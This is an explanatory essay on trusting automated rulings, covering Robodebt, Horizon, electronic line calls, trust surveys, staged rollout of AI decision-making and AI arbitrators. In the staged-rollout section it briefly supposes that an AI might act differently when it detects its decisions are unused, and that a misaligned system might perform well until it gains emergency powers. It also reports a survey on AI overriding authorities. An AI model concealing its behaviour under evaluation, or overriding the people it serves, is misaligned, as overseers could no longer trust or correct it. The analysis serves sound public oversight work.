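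500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

The system therefore concludes that she should have received 13 × A$50 = A$650, and demands the other A$5,850 back.

Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Many people on unemployment benefit have irregular work or have just lost or found a job, so the method was least accurate for the people it targeted.

The law required the department to establish that a debt existed, but in practice the department wrote to people asking them to confirm or correct the income figures, sometimes for years long past. If someone didn't reply or couldn't find her old payslips, the department used the average. It had the power to get records from employers, and its staff had often done so when they investigated about 20,000 cases a year. But at its height, the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week.

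In 2021 Bernard Murphy, a Federal Court judge, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 of them. The government agreed to repay the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Officials were warned repeatedly. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, decided that an average did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same complaint could not easily learn of Carney's decision. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that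 the method was unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft.

The government could also avoid a general ruling by backing down in individual cases. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it and dropped the claim before the court could rule on the method. Deanna Amato continued her case after the department dropped her debt too. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for her debt. By then it had stopped relying on averages alone.

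The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Holmes found that the proposal to ministers had left out the legal problem, and she referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. She recommended that governments using automated decisions offer a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

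### Why tennis players accept calls they cannot overturn

Professional tennis players also have to accept a computer's decisions, often with no right of appeal. At most large tournaments, cameras track the ball and a recorded voice announces when it is out. Several players questioned the system's accuracy at Wimbledon in 2025, the first year the tournament had no line judges. But most players play by its calls week after week, even with a lot of money at stake.

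A likely reason is that people can independently measure where a ball lands. Testers can compare the system's estimates with high-speed video before a tournament, and typical errors are a few millimetres. Players had also spent years using the same technology to challenge human line judges and had often seen it prove them wrong. The tournament gains nothing from calling a particular player's shot out, whereas the Post Office and the Australian government were claiming money from the people who disputed their computers.

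This is easier to see on clay courts, where the ball leaves a mark. In Madrid in 2025, Alexander Zverev was so sure a call was wrong that he photographed the mark with his phone. Marks don't always show exactly where the ball touched the ground, but players seem less willing to accept a call when they have what looks like evidence against it.

The system failed during a match at Wimbledon that summer. Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal, a British player, when Kartal hit a ball long and the system did not call it out. The umpire stopped play, learned that the system had not tracked the ball and ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won the game, and Pavlyuchenkova told the umpire that he had stolen it from her, though she went on to win the match.

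The organisers found that an operator had mistakenly switched off tracking on part of the court for one game, and the system had missed three calls. Nobody had told the umpire that tracking was off. This was dangerous because the system makes no call when a ball is in, so silence could mean either that the ball was in or that the system was off. But television viewers could see the mistake almost at once. The organisers apologised and removed the operators' ability to switch off tracking manually.

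### What separates the three cases

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the decisive records? | Fujitsu | Employers, and people who had kept payslips | Organisers and broadcasters |
| Was there independent technical evidence? | Not enough to succeed until 2019 | Little was needed, because the flaw lay in the method | Yes, from tests before use |
| Who had to prove an error? | In practice, the sub-postmaster | In practice, the benefit claimant | Nobody, because the call is usually final |
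| Could people establish the truth later? | Often, from audit data | Usually, from payslips | Usually within minutes, from video |

The burden of proof cannot be the whole explanation, because a tennis player has even less chance of overturning an electronic line call than a sub-postmaster had of winning in court. Players can accept this because testers have measured the system's accuracy and everyone can see many of its mistakes. Nobody had shown that Horizon's figures were reliable enough to convict people, and the only way to find out was through records that defendants could not get.

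A government with an AI governor could publish the system's records, pay for independent experts and make officials prove that a ruling is sound. This would help a lot with tax bills and benefits, where people can establish the truth afterwards. It would help less with the border closure, because no record shows what would have happened if the border had stayed open. It would also help less with a far more capable governor, whose records even an expert like Coyne might not be able to follow.

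### Whether a better system would avoid this

Horizon was full of bugs, and Robodebt used an obviously flawed method. One could object that they are poor guides to a competent AI governor, which would notice that a woman had changed jobs halfway through the year and would not send her the bill.

The objection is right about that kind of mistake. Even today's AI systems could probably compare payslips with benefit claims much better than Robodebt did, and a governor that made fewer errors would wrong fewer people. But a system's reputation also affects how many of its errors officials correct. Suppose a crude system makes 1,000 wrong rulings a year, and officials who know its faults correct 900 of them. A better system makes only 200, but officials trust it so much that they correct none, which leaves twice as many people with wrong rulings as the crude system does. If officials corrected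 90% of the better system's errors, only 20 would remain. But the more accurate a system is, the more reasonable it seems to dismiss each complaint about its rulings.

Disputes are also one way a system becomes competent. The experts in the Horizon case agreed that the later version was more reliable partly because the Post Office had found faults in live use and fixed them. If it had taken complaints seriously in 2001, it would presumably have had a better system sooner. Its managers already believed their system was competent. In 2015 the Post Office said publicly that there was no evidence that computer faults had caused money to go missing at the branches in question.

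Two scandals cannot show how often presuming that a computer is right leads to injustice. Courts rely on breathalysers and speed cameras every day, mostly without trouble, and nobody holds a public inquiry into a system that works. But Horizon and Robodebt came to light because audit data and payslips eventually showed that people had been telling the truth, and similar injustices that left no such records may never have been discovered.

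## What surveys and experiments show about trust in machine rulings

Opinion surveys seem to disagree about whether people would accept rulings by an AI governor. One widely quoted figure is that 58% of people around the world trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But in an American survey in the summer of 2026, only 26% would let AI assist with parole decisions without making the final call. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers asked and whom they asked. The results also suggest that trust in machine rulings depends less on evidence of competence than on who wins, whether a human signs the ruling, and how people feel about politicians.

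### Where the 58% comes from

The Global Dialogues are online surveys run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. In the fourth round, in 2025, about 1,050 people rated their trust in chatbots and in elected officials separately. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, by Tech and Social Cohesion, reports that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. In the same round, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives.

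The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* claims that 58% trust chatbots more than elected representatives, but this doesn't follow from the ratings, in which 58% trust their chatbot and 28% trust elected representatives. The share who trust their chatbot but not their representatives could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts representatives also trusts their chatbot, to 58%, if nobody trusts both.

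The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that 38% of respondents think AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives, and that this finding has held steady in every survey round. The share was 36.6% in the ninth round. The organisation's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, puts it at 58%, which is almost certainly a mix-up.

Trusting a chatbot to act in one's best interests is mostly a belief about its alignment, while thinking that AI could make better decisions is a belief about its competence. Neither is the same as wanting AI to rule, which the ninth round, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, asked about more directly. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, 8.4% wanted a human to, and 49.7% wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues while they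 decided for themselves.

The 3.7% who chose the AI is a much smaller share than the 36.6% who think AI could decide better than politicians, but here people could also keep the decision themselves. Among the roughly 130 people who wanted somebody else to decide, about three in ten chose the AI. The two results are compatible, because perhaps a third of respondents would prefer an AI to a human representative while most would rather decide for themselves.

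Many people also object to AI rulings no matter how good they are. Even if AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said the same about deciding the rules everyone lives under. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because "we humans are the ones affected". Better test scores would not answer this objection, because it is about the AI's right to rule.

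These percentages don't represent the world's population. The organisation recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 67% were under 35. They were also unusually urban and comfortable with technology, so they may well be keener on AI than most people.

### What Americans would let AI decide

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults about AI's role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% said AI should have no part. For parole, 26% would let AI assist but not make the final call, so the share who would accept some role for it is a little higher. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist.

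YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to compare AI with professionals in various jobs. Only 10% thought AI was better at judging court cases, and 57% thought it was worse. For writing legislation, the figures were 12% and 47%. Only 13% thought AI would be better than professionals at judging cases within ten years, and 17% thought so for writing legislation.

The wording may explain part of the gap between YouGov's 12% and the Global Dialogues' 37%. The people who write American laws professionally are largely elected representatives and their staff, but "people who do these things professionally" suggests skill, while "elected representatives" reminds many people of politicians they dislike. The samples also differ, so the wording can't explain the whole gap.

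*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people would rely on an AI they knew was competent. In March 2026, interviewers telephoned 1,397 randomly selected American adults and asked them to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% would want both a human and the AI, 14% only the human and 3% only the AI. Wanting both can be sensible, though one of the researchers takes the result as a sign of distrust. A less accurate radiologist may still catch some of the AI's mistakes, as long as she doesn't overrule too many of its correct readings.

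The highest support for AI rule comes from a survey of 1,496 likely American voters under 40, conducted in autumn 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) shows that 41% supported taking power away from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy, while 49% opposed it. Smaller shares would let an AI determine people's rights (36%) or put it in command of the world's largest militaries (35%).

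The wording of the questions encouraged these answers. Before asking about lawmakers, the pollsters mentioned "significant advancements" in AI and told people that many Americans were unhappy with their officials. They then asked people to suppose that AI continued to improve. In the military question, they said the purpose would be to reduce deaths in war. They didn't mention a risk in any of the three questions.

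The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll in partnership with a website called StoppingSocialism.com. Its press release, *Heartland/Rasmussen Poll* (2025), describes the poll as "shocking". An organisation that wants to raise the alarm has reason to welcome a high number, though the institute may have been surprised that support was higher among conservatives. According to The Washington Times (2025), 50% of conservatives would let AI determine people's rights, compared with 25% of liberals.

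| Survey | What people compared or chose between | What the answer mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project | AI and elected representatives | Belief about competence, mixed with dislike of politicians |
| Rutgers | No AI, AI that assists and AI that decides | Willingness to give AI authority |
| YouGov | AI and professionals | Belief about competence |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI, a human or both, with the AI proven more accurate | Willingness to rely on AI alone |
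| Rasmussen Reports | Present lawmakers and an improved future AI | Openness to a hypothetical replacement, after a reminder of grievances |

### Dislike of politicians

In January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT appeared, researchers at Spain's IE University surveyed 2,500 adults in seven European countries. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that a quarter of them would rather have AI make policy decisions than politicians. AI had no record of good policy decisions for them to judge, so their answers presumably reflected their opinion of politicians more than their opinion of AI.

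The Collective Intelligence Project also interprets its results as a sign of low confidence in human institutions. Trust of this kind is fragile because a government would choose the AI governor and a company would build it. In the 2025 Global Dialogues, 55% of people trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

Many people also doubt that governments will use AI well. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a survey of people in its member countries, which are mostly rich democracies. It asked how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six things, such as cutting costs and treating people fairly. 35% were not confident about any of the six, and 22% were confident about at least five. More people expected better-tailored services (43%) than fair treatment (35%) or openness about how agencies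 use AI (34%).

People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI. This is compatible with the idea that distrust of politicians makes AI attractive, because someone who is fed up with politicians can prefer an AI to them and still distrust any AI that politicians control. If people do hold both views, some of the support for replacing politicians with AI would disappear when a particular government proposed a particular system.

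American politics gives another reason to doubt that trust in AI follows its competence. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, after a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president, Rutgers found that 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident, while overall confidence had barely changed. AI systems had improved greatly, but they had improved for everyone, so if people were judging the systems' abilities, confidence should have moved in the same direction in both parties.

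### A robot judge for John Smith

Unlike surveys of what people say about AI in general, experiments can show what changes their minds. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans to read about a man called John Smith and rate how fairly the legal system had treated him. The study used three stories, and Smith lost in all of them. In one, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, he applied for bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he awaited sentencing for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack while he was robbing her.

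The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John got a hearing, and whether people could understand how the decision-maker reached it. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate. Participants still rated the human proceedings as fairer, a difference the researchers call the human-AI fairness gap.

A hearing made the AI judge seem fairer, even though John only spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. An interpretable decision also helped. But hearings raised the ratings of human judges too. The fairness gap could close completely when the AI judge offered something the human judge didn't, such as a hearing. This comparison is unequal but may be realistic, because officials often decide small claims on paper to avoid the expense of hearings, and an AI system could offer everyone a hearing at little cost.

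Chen and colleagues also asked why people considered the AI less fair. The gap had more to do with doubts about its accuracy and thoroughness than with a feeling that it couldn't understand John or hadn't let him speak. They suggest that proof of greater accuracy might eventually close the gap. This is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and people who already dislike the idea of a robot judge may rate it as less accurate for that reason.

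It is also hard to reconcile with the 70.6% in the Global Dialogues who would never let AI set a criminal sentence, however accurate it was. Perhaps people state a principle when asked for a general rule, but think about accuracy when they read about a particular case. Or perhaps many don't believe a researcher who tells them that an AI is accurate.

Two newer experiments suggest that the gap is real and its size depends on the case. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) showed 264 people a legal decision and varied only what they learned about who had made it. People rated the decision as significantly less fair when they thought it came from an AI judge.

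Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological Features of Dispute Content and Public Acceptance of AI*, asked 1,384 people in Japan how acceptable AI judges would be in 46 kinds of dispute. The disputes fell into two groups, those about personal relationships and those about institutions and procedures. People strongly preferred a human judge in the first group. They were more open to AI in the second, but still usually preferred a human. A second study, with 596 people, found the same division. People's expectations of AI explained about a quarter of the variation in how acceptable they found it, more than any other factor.

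This preference is fairly convenient for governments, because officials can often check the answer in a dispute about a missed deadline or a benefit payment. A border closure doesn't fit easily into either group. It is an official public health order, but a woman who can't get home to her dying father will not see it as procedural.

### A human signature

Having a human sign machine rulings seems to be the simplest way to make them more acceptable. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, again about bail, sentencing and arbitration. The decision came from a human, from an algorithm, or from a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. The human's review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief, according to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*,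 NJB's announcement of a talk about the research.

Even minimal human review eliminated the fairness gap. Demir and colleagues also found that people saw joint decisions by a human and an AI much as they saw human ones. Their study alone is weak evidence of this. If they divided their 264 participants equally among three groups, they had only an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 0.42 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a smaller one. The experiments with 7,651 people make the result much more convincing.

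Chen and colleagues warn that this creates a risk of human-washing, in which nominal human review makes an automated decision look acceptable without checking it. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 wrong bail decisions in 10,000. Judges correct 60 of these errors if they review each case thoroughly, but only five if they spend a minute on each. The brief reviews leave 55 more people wronged, yet public trust doesn't fall if people consider both procedures equally fair.

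Governments and companies would therefore gain little public approval by paying for thorough review. Arrangements such as the AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator, in which a human arbitrator finalises the draft award, might look equally fair to outsiders whether the human studied the draft or skimmed it. The parties to a real dispute would probably care more about the difference than people reading a story online, since the parties are paying for the review and could lose the case.

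Human review closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because people who expect human judges to be biased are less reassured when one is involved. A government that looked only at the average would miss that human review worked less well for some of the people with the most reason to worry about bail and sentencing.

According to the title of a 2026 article by Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach, listed by Erasmus University Rotterdam, providing reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. Reasons are useful if they help people find mistakes, but persuasive ones could also raise trust in unsound rulings.

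### Winners and losers

People are much happier with a decision that goes their way, including when an AI makes it. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, presented 929 people with four situations in which an AI system allocated resources. They varied whether the result was favourable and whether the system revealed little, a moderate amount or a lot about how it worked. A favourable result was the strongest predictor of whether people thought the system was fair, trusted it, accepted its decision and would use it.

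A good result can be evidence of competence, as when a system meant to find people suitable jobs finds you one. But when people compete for a fixed budget, each person's result mostly shows whether that person won. A benefits system that approved every application, including the fraudulent ones, would be incompetent even though it pleased every applicant.

Esch and colleagues also found evidence that transparency had no overall effect. This seems to conflict with the John Smith experiments, in which interpretable decisions reduced the fairness gap. The studies used different situations and different kinds of explanation, which may account for the conflict. Or explanations may matter more to people who lose, as Esch and colleagues expected when they designed their study. That would fit the John Smith experiments, in which he lost every time.

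Whether a government can function depends mostly on how people respond when decisions go against them, because those who get what they want rarely refuse to obey. Elections depend on what political scientists call losers' consent, which is the willingness of people who didn't get what they wanted to accept a decision as legitimate. An AI governor would depend on it too.

In an experiment with 181 people, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried to increase losers' consent, which is people's willingness to accept a decision that goes against them. An AI interviewer talked to some of them for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on issues such as the minimum wage and hiring. Some participants then explored a chart of the people interviewed, where they could hear recordings of those on other sides of the issue describing their experiences. At the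 end, participants saw what the majority had decided on proposals such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour.

All the participants faced decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had used the chart saw the decisions as more legitimate, trusted them more and understood other people's views better. They didn't consistently become more willing to talk to people they disagreed with, perhaps because the chart also showed how divided everyone was.

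This is encouraging for uses of AI that help people make decisions together, but it is much weaker evidence that people would accept defeat by an AI governor. The losers in the experiment had been outvoted by other people, and hearing those people's stories gave them a reason to accept the result. Someone who loses to an AI governor has no majority to listen to. The governor could play her recordings of people who benefit from its ruling, but it could do that for a bad ruling too.

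### After one visible mistake

People can lose trust in a machine quickly once they see it make a mistake. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people watch an algorithm make forecasts, then choose whether to bet on it or on a human forecaster. People who had seen the algorithm err were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

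How much one mistake should affect trust in a system depends on how many rulings were checked. Suppose a competent system gets 1% of its rulings wrong and an incompetent one gets 5% wrong. If somebody checks one ruling at random and it is wrong, the odds that the system is competent should fall to a fifth of what they were. But if she checks 100 rulings and finds exactly one mistake, the odds should rise about twelvefold, because a competent system has a 37% chance of that result and an incompetent one only 3%. Most people will never see the other 99 rulings. They will hear about the mistake because a journalist went looking for one, and any system that makes thousands of rulings will get some wrong.

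However, people have good reason to take a machine's mistake more seriously than a person's, since a single model may repeat it in every similar case, much as Horizon's faults affected many branches. Whether one visible error should destroy trust therefore depends on whether it will recur, and people who read about it in the news usually can't tell.

The larger problem is that the most visible mistakes are not necessarily the worst. People could stop trusting an AI governor because it sent a dead man a tax bill, but keep trusting it after it closed a border needlessly, if nobody could prove the closure was a mistake.

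In a more recent survey, the sixth round of the Global Dialogues, 94% of people who used AI daily at work wanted a person to step in when the AI made an error. About eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if this made them slower. The OECD reports that public resistance was a potential obstacle in almost half of the government uses of AI it reviewed, and that earlier scandals involving algorithms had sometimes contributed to this resistance.

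### Whether people will trust too readily

Most of these results suggest that people trust machines too little to accept an AI governor. But people might instead get used to AI and hand it power without asking for evidence.

The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 28% of people in its 2025 Global Dialogues thought an AI system should go against existing rules or the authorities when it works out that this would produce a better result. After talking to AI, 44.5% felt more certain of their beliefs and 4.8% felt less certain. Regular use also seems to increase people's confidence more than their knowledge. Among Americans who use AI every day, 82% told Rutgers researchers they understood the basics of how it works. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users were right 49% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone surveyed.

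On the other hand, professionals who get advice from algorithms don't seem to follow it blindly. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, finds that tools that advise judges on bail and sentencing have had little or no effect on their decisions. This is reassuring about judges' independence but less so about their judgment, since a judge who ignores good advice isn't checking it either. The finding also doesn't show what judges would do with a much more capable adviser that was nearly always right.

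The public may trust AI too little in some cases and too much in others. People may reject a system that would make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, and accept a worse one because a judge glanced at its output. Their trust should depend on how competent the system is, but little in these studies suggests that it would.

If doubts about accuracy cause much of the fairness gap, publishing test results could give people better grounds for their trust. But a company could also close the gap by advertising an accuracy figure that nobody had checked. For rulings such as border closures, an honest government might have no tested accuracy figure to publish.

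### What hypothetical cases leave out

The participants in these experiments thought about John Smith's case for only a few minutes, and none of them risked going to prison. A real defendant has much more at stake, which may make her either angrier about an AI judge or more interested in whether it is accurate. Her lawyer and friends could also influence her opinion of it.

People can also put up with things they say they would not accept. Rutgers found that 72% of American adults had used a major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50% in late 2024. Yet half said they were worried about AI, including 48% of those who used it every day. Nearly a third of working adults said their job required them to use it. People might similarly obey an AI governor that they had told pollsters they would never accept, particularly if they had no alternative, so their obedience would not show that they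 trusted it.

There is even less evidence about trust in a governor far more capable than any human. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on experiments within surveys, and more than a quarter concerned the United States. Hardly any dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. When pollsters ask about "an advanced AI system" that runs the country, some people probably imagine a chatbot like ChatGPT and others a machine from a film.

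A more useful study would follow people who had received real rulings. A court could randomly assign small claims to a human or an AI system, with the parties' consent, and have independent lawyers check the rulings for mistakes. Researchers could then see whether people who lost because of a mistake appealed more often than people who lost correctly decided cases. If they did, their distrust would help to find mistakes. If both groups appealed equally often, the appeals would reflect only a dislike of losing.

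## Giving authority in stages, with human sign-off and appeal

A government can start an AI system on decisions that do little harm if they are wrong, rather than on ones like closing the borders, and extend its authority as evidence of its competence comes in. Auditors, appeal judges and the officials who sign its rulings can catch some of its errors.

### Five stages

Suppose an office decides 20,000 applications a year for home-repair grants of up to £500, and the government wants to know whether an AI system could decide them instead.

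The office could begin with shadow running, in which the system and the officials decide the same real cases but only the officials' decisions take effect. The cases are new, so the system can't have read about their outcomes in training. If the system and the officials disagree on 4% of 5,000 applications, a panel can read those 200 files and pick the better decision without knowing who made it. The panel should also read a sample of the other 4,800, because the system and the officials may share mistakes. But nobody will find out what would have happened if the system's decisions had taken effect, and the system may behave differently if it detects that its decisions aren't being used.

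In the second stage, the system's rulings take effect, but only where the office can easily undo them. This gives the first evidence of how people respond. If builders discover that the system approves any application that mentions damp, most applications will soon mention it. The office will also find out whether the rulings are as reversible as it thought, since paying a wrongly refused grant in March doesn't help much if the roof leaked all winter.

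In the third stage, a lottery sends some applications to officials and the rest to the system. The two groups are alike on average, so a consistent difference in results comes from who decided. If officials get 4% of applications wrong and the system 3%, the office needs about 5,300 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence. Collecting that many would take a little over six months.

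In the fourth stage, the system makes binding rulings, and officials look at a case only if somebody appeals or an auditor picks it. In the fifth, the government widens the system's scope, for example to grants of £50,000 or to evictions.

| Stage | New evidence | Reason to go on | Reason to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Disagreements with officials on new cases | Blind reviewers find its decisions at least as good | Rulings that no competent official would defend |
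| Small reversible decisions | Effects of its own choices | Officials find and undo its errors quickly | One error repeated in many cases, or harm that nobody could undo |
| Random assignment | Difference in results between AI and human cases | Fewer errors, and none more serious | More grave errors, even if there are fewer errors overall |
| Binding rulings with appeal | Reversals, and audits of cases nobody appealed | Audits find little that appeals missed | Audits find grave errors that nobody appealed |
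| Wider scope | Results on the new kind of case | The new kind has been through the earlier stages | Officials could no longer take the work back |

The government should write down exact thresholds before each stage begins. By the fourth stage, ministers will have announced the savings and will find it easy to explain away a disappointing result.

### From small cases to large ones

A system could decide grants perfectly for five years and still be dangerous in an epidemic. By the 3/n rule, 100,000 grant rulings without a grave error put the rate of grave errors below about 3 in 100,000, but only for grants.

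Suppose that 99% of the systems that would handle an epidemic well pass all the stages for granting authority, and so do 90% of those that would handle one badly. Passing then multiplies the odds that a system would handle an epidemic well by 1.1, which raises a 50% chance to about 52%. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones, but the result will be similar whenever bad systems can pass the stages easily.

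A misaligned system that was waiting for emergency powers would also have every reason to decide grants well.

Random assignment also becomes impractical. If officials make a catastrophic ruling once in 50,000 cases and the system once in 100,000, detecting the difference would take about 2.4 million cases in each group, or more than 200 years of grant applications.

A government can restrict the scope or duration of some large decisions, so that a bad order does less harm before somebody examines it. It could let the system close one airport before it closes them all, or make every closure lapse after 72 hours unless a minister renews it. But closing one airport may be useless against a virus that arrives through the others, and a missile strike can't be undone. For decisions like these, the final stage gives the system authority beyond anything the earlier stages tested.

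### An arbitrator that started with small disputes

The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human to finalise, is an example of starting small. Arbitration is private, but courts enforce the awards, so a mistake can cost someone money. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) reports that the service opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Both parties must opt in. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* adds that the claims must be of low value and that the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards.

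A case goes through four steps:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
2. The system writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and the parties comment on it.
3. A human arbitrator reviews this account and the comments. The system then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
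4. The system drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises if necessary and issues.

The parties are good at checking the summary. A builder, for example, will notice if it leaves out his largest invoice. But according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. Only the arbitrator checks the reasoning, and the parties can't tell whether he changed any of it.

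The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. These are its own early figures, and they don't measure whether the awards were right. Construction lawyers and arbitrators from the association's panel gave feedback during development, and an association committee supervises the system. No outside body appears to have published a study of the system's accuracy. The association doesn't seem to have published how often arbitrators change the outcome in the draft, which is the simplest relevant figure.

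Appeals are unlikely to fill this gap. American courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding his powers, and ordinarily not because he got the facts or the law wrong.

The association could get better evidence fairly cheaply by having a second arbitrator decide some of the cases without seeing the draft. Its Resolution Simulator, launched in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026), also comes close to shadow running. The simulator uses the same reasoning to give one party to a dispute a non-binding decision before formal proceedings begin. The association could compare these decisions with later awards, although the simulator works from only one side's submissions.

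The organization that runs the AI Arbitrator plans to extend it to other industries and higher-value claims. It says that starting with a narrow kind of case allowed it to test the system's accuracy, so it should publish those results before expanding.

### A minister appointed before it had a job

Albania started by giving an AI the title of minister. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, made Diella, until then a chatbot on the government's services portal, responsible for public procurement, which means choosing the companies that get government contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that parliament approved the cabinet's programme with 82 votes out of 140 while the opposition boycotted.

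Diella does not appear to have decided any tenders. A year after Diella's appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that the system's role in tenders was still unclear, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). The head of the procurement agency told the network that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. So there was no finished tender system to test, and the government does not appear to have published any test results.

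It is also unclear who would answer for a bad decision. Kayser-Bril notes in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a decree makes Rama responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning". But ABC Color reports that the government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions. In October 2026, the Constitutional Court let the appointment stand but held that AI cannot take over public powers.

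Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August 2026 they had charged the agency's director, her deputy and two company owners, but had not indicted anyone. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone used Diella to commit irregularities.

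The allegations still matter, because even a competent system will choose the wrong bidder if the people who run it tamper with its data. Kayser-Bril warned in 2025 that a tender system nobody could audit would let officials favour a company without leaving a trace.

On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement model. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a file on each company so that bidders don't have to collect their paperwork again. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, and says in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that, contrary to the original idea, the process will not be closed off inside Diella and anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand. This change is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether either system will ever choose a winning bidder.

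Albania could still test Diella on real tenders first, while officials kept making the decisions. It would have to choose carefully what to compare Diella's results with, because if officials rigged some tenders, a system that matched their decisions every time would have learned to copy the rigging.

### When a signature is a check

Human sign-off is a check only if the person signing would refuse a bad draft. She must be able to see what is wrong with it, and she needs enough time, access to the evidence behind it, and a boss who won't punish her for slowing things down.

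An arbitrator in Quebec signed an award that fell far short of this standard. He dismissed a claim for C$1,225,000 because the notice of dispute came three years after the dispute arose, past the 90-day deadline. According to Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law*, most of his legal support was an article nobody could trace and four court decisions that did not exist. A fifth decision was real but irrelevant. The losing party looked up the citations, and in April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled the award because the arbitrator had delegated part of his decision to AI.

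The outcome may well have been right, given how late the notice was. The court objected to the missing check, which it noticed only because the AI had made such crude mistakes. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect over-reliance without such mistakes. A better system would cite real cases, and an arbitrator who signed its drafts unread would probably never be caught. Several arbitral institutions, including the AAA-ICDR, tell arbitrators not to delegate their judgment to AI, according to Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration*, but such a rule is hard to enforce.

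Approval rates alone are weak evidence of whether an official is checking the drafts she signs. If she signs 200 in a row unchanged, either the drafts were all good or she isn't checking them. If one draft in 20 is faulty, the chance that all 200 were good is about 1 in 28,500, so she is almost certainly missing errors. But if one in 1,000 is faulty, the chance is 82%, so a careful official would probably have the same record.

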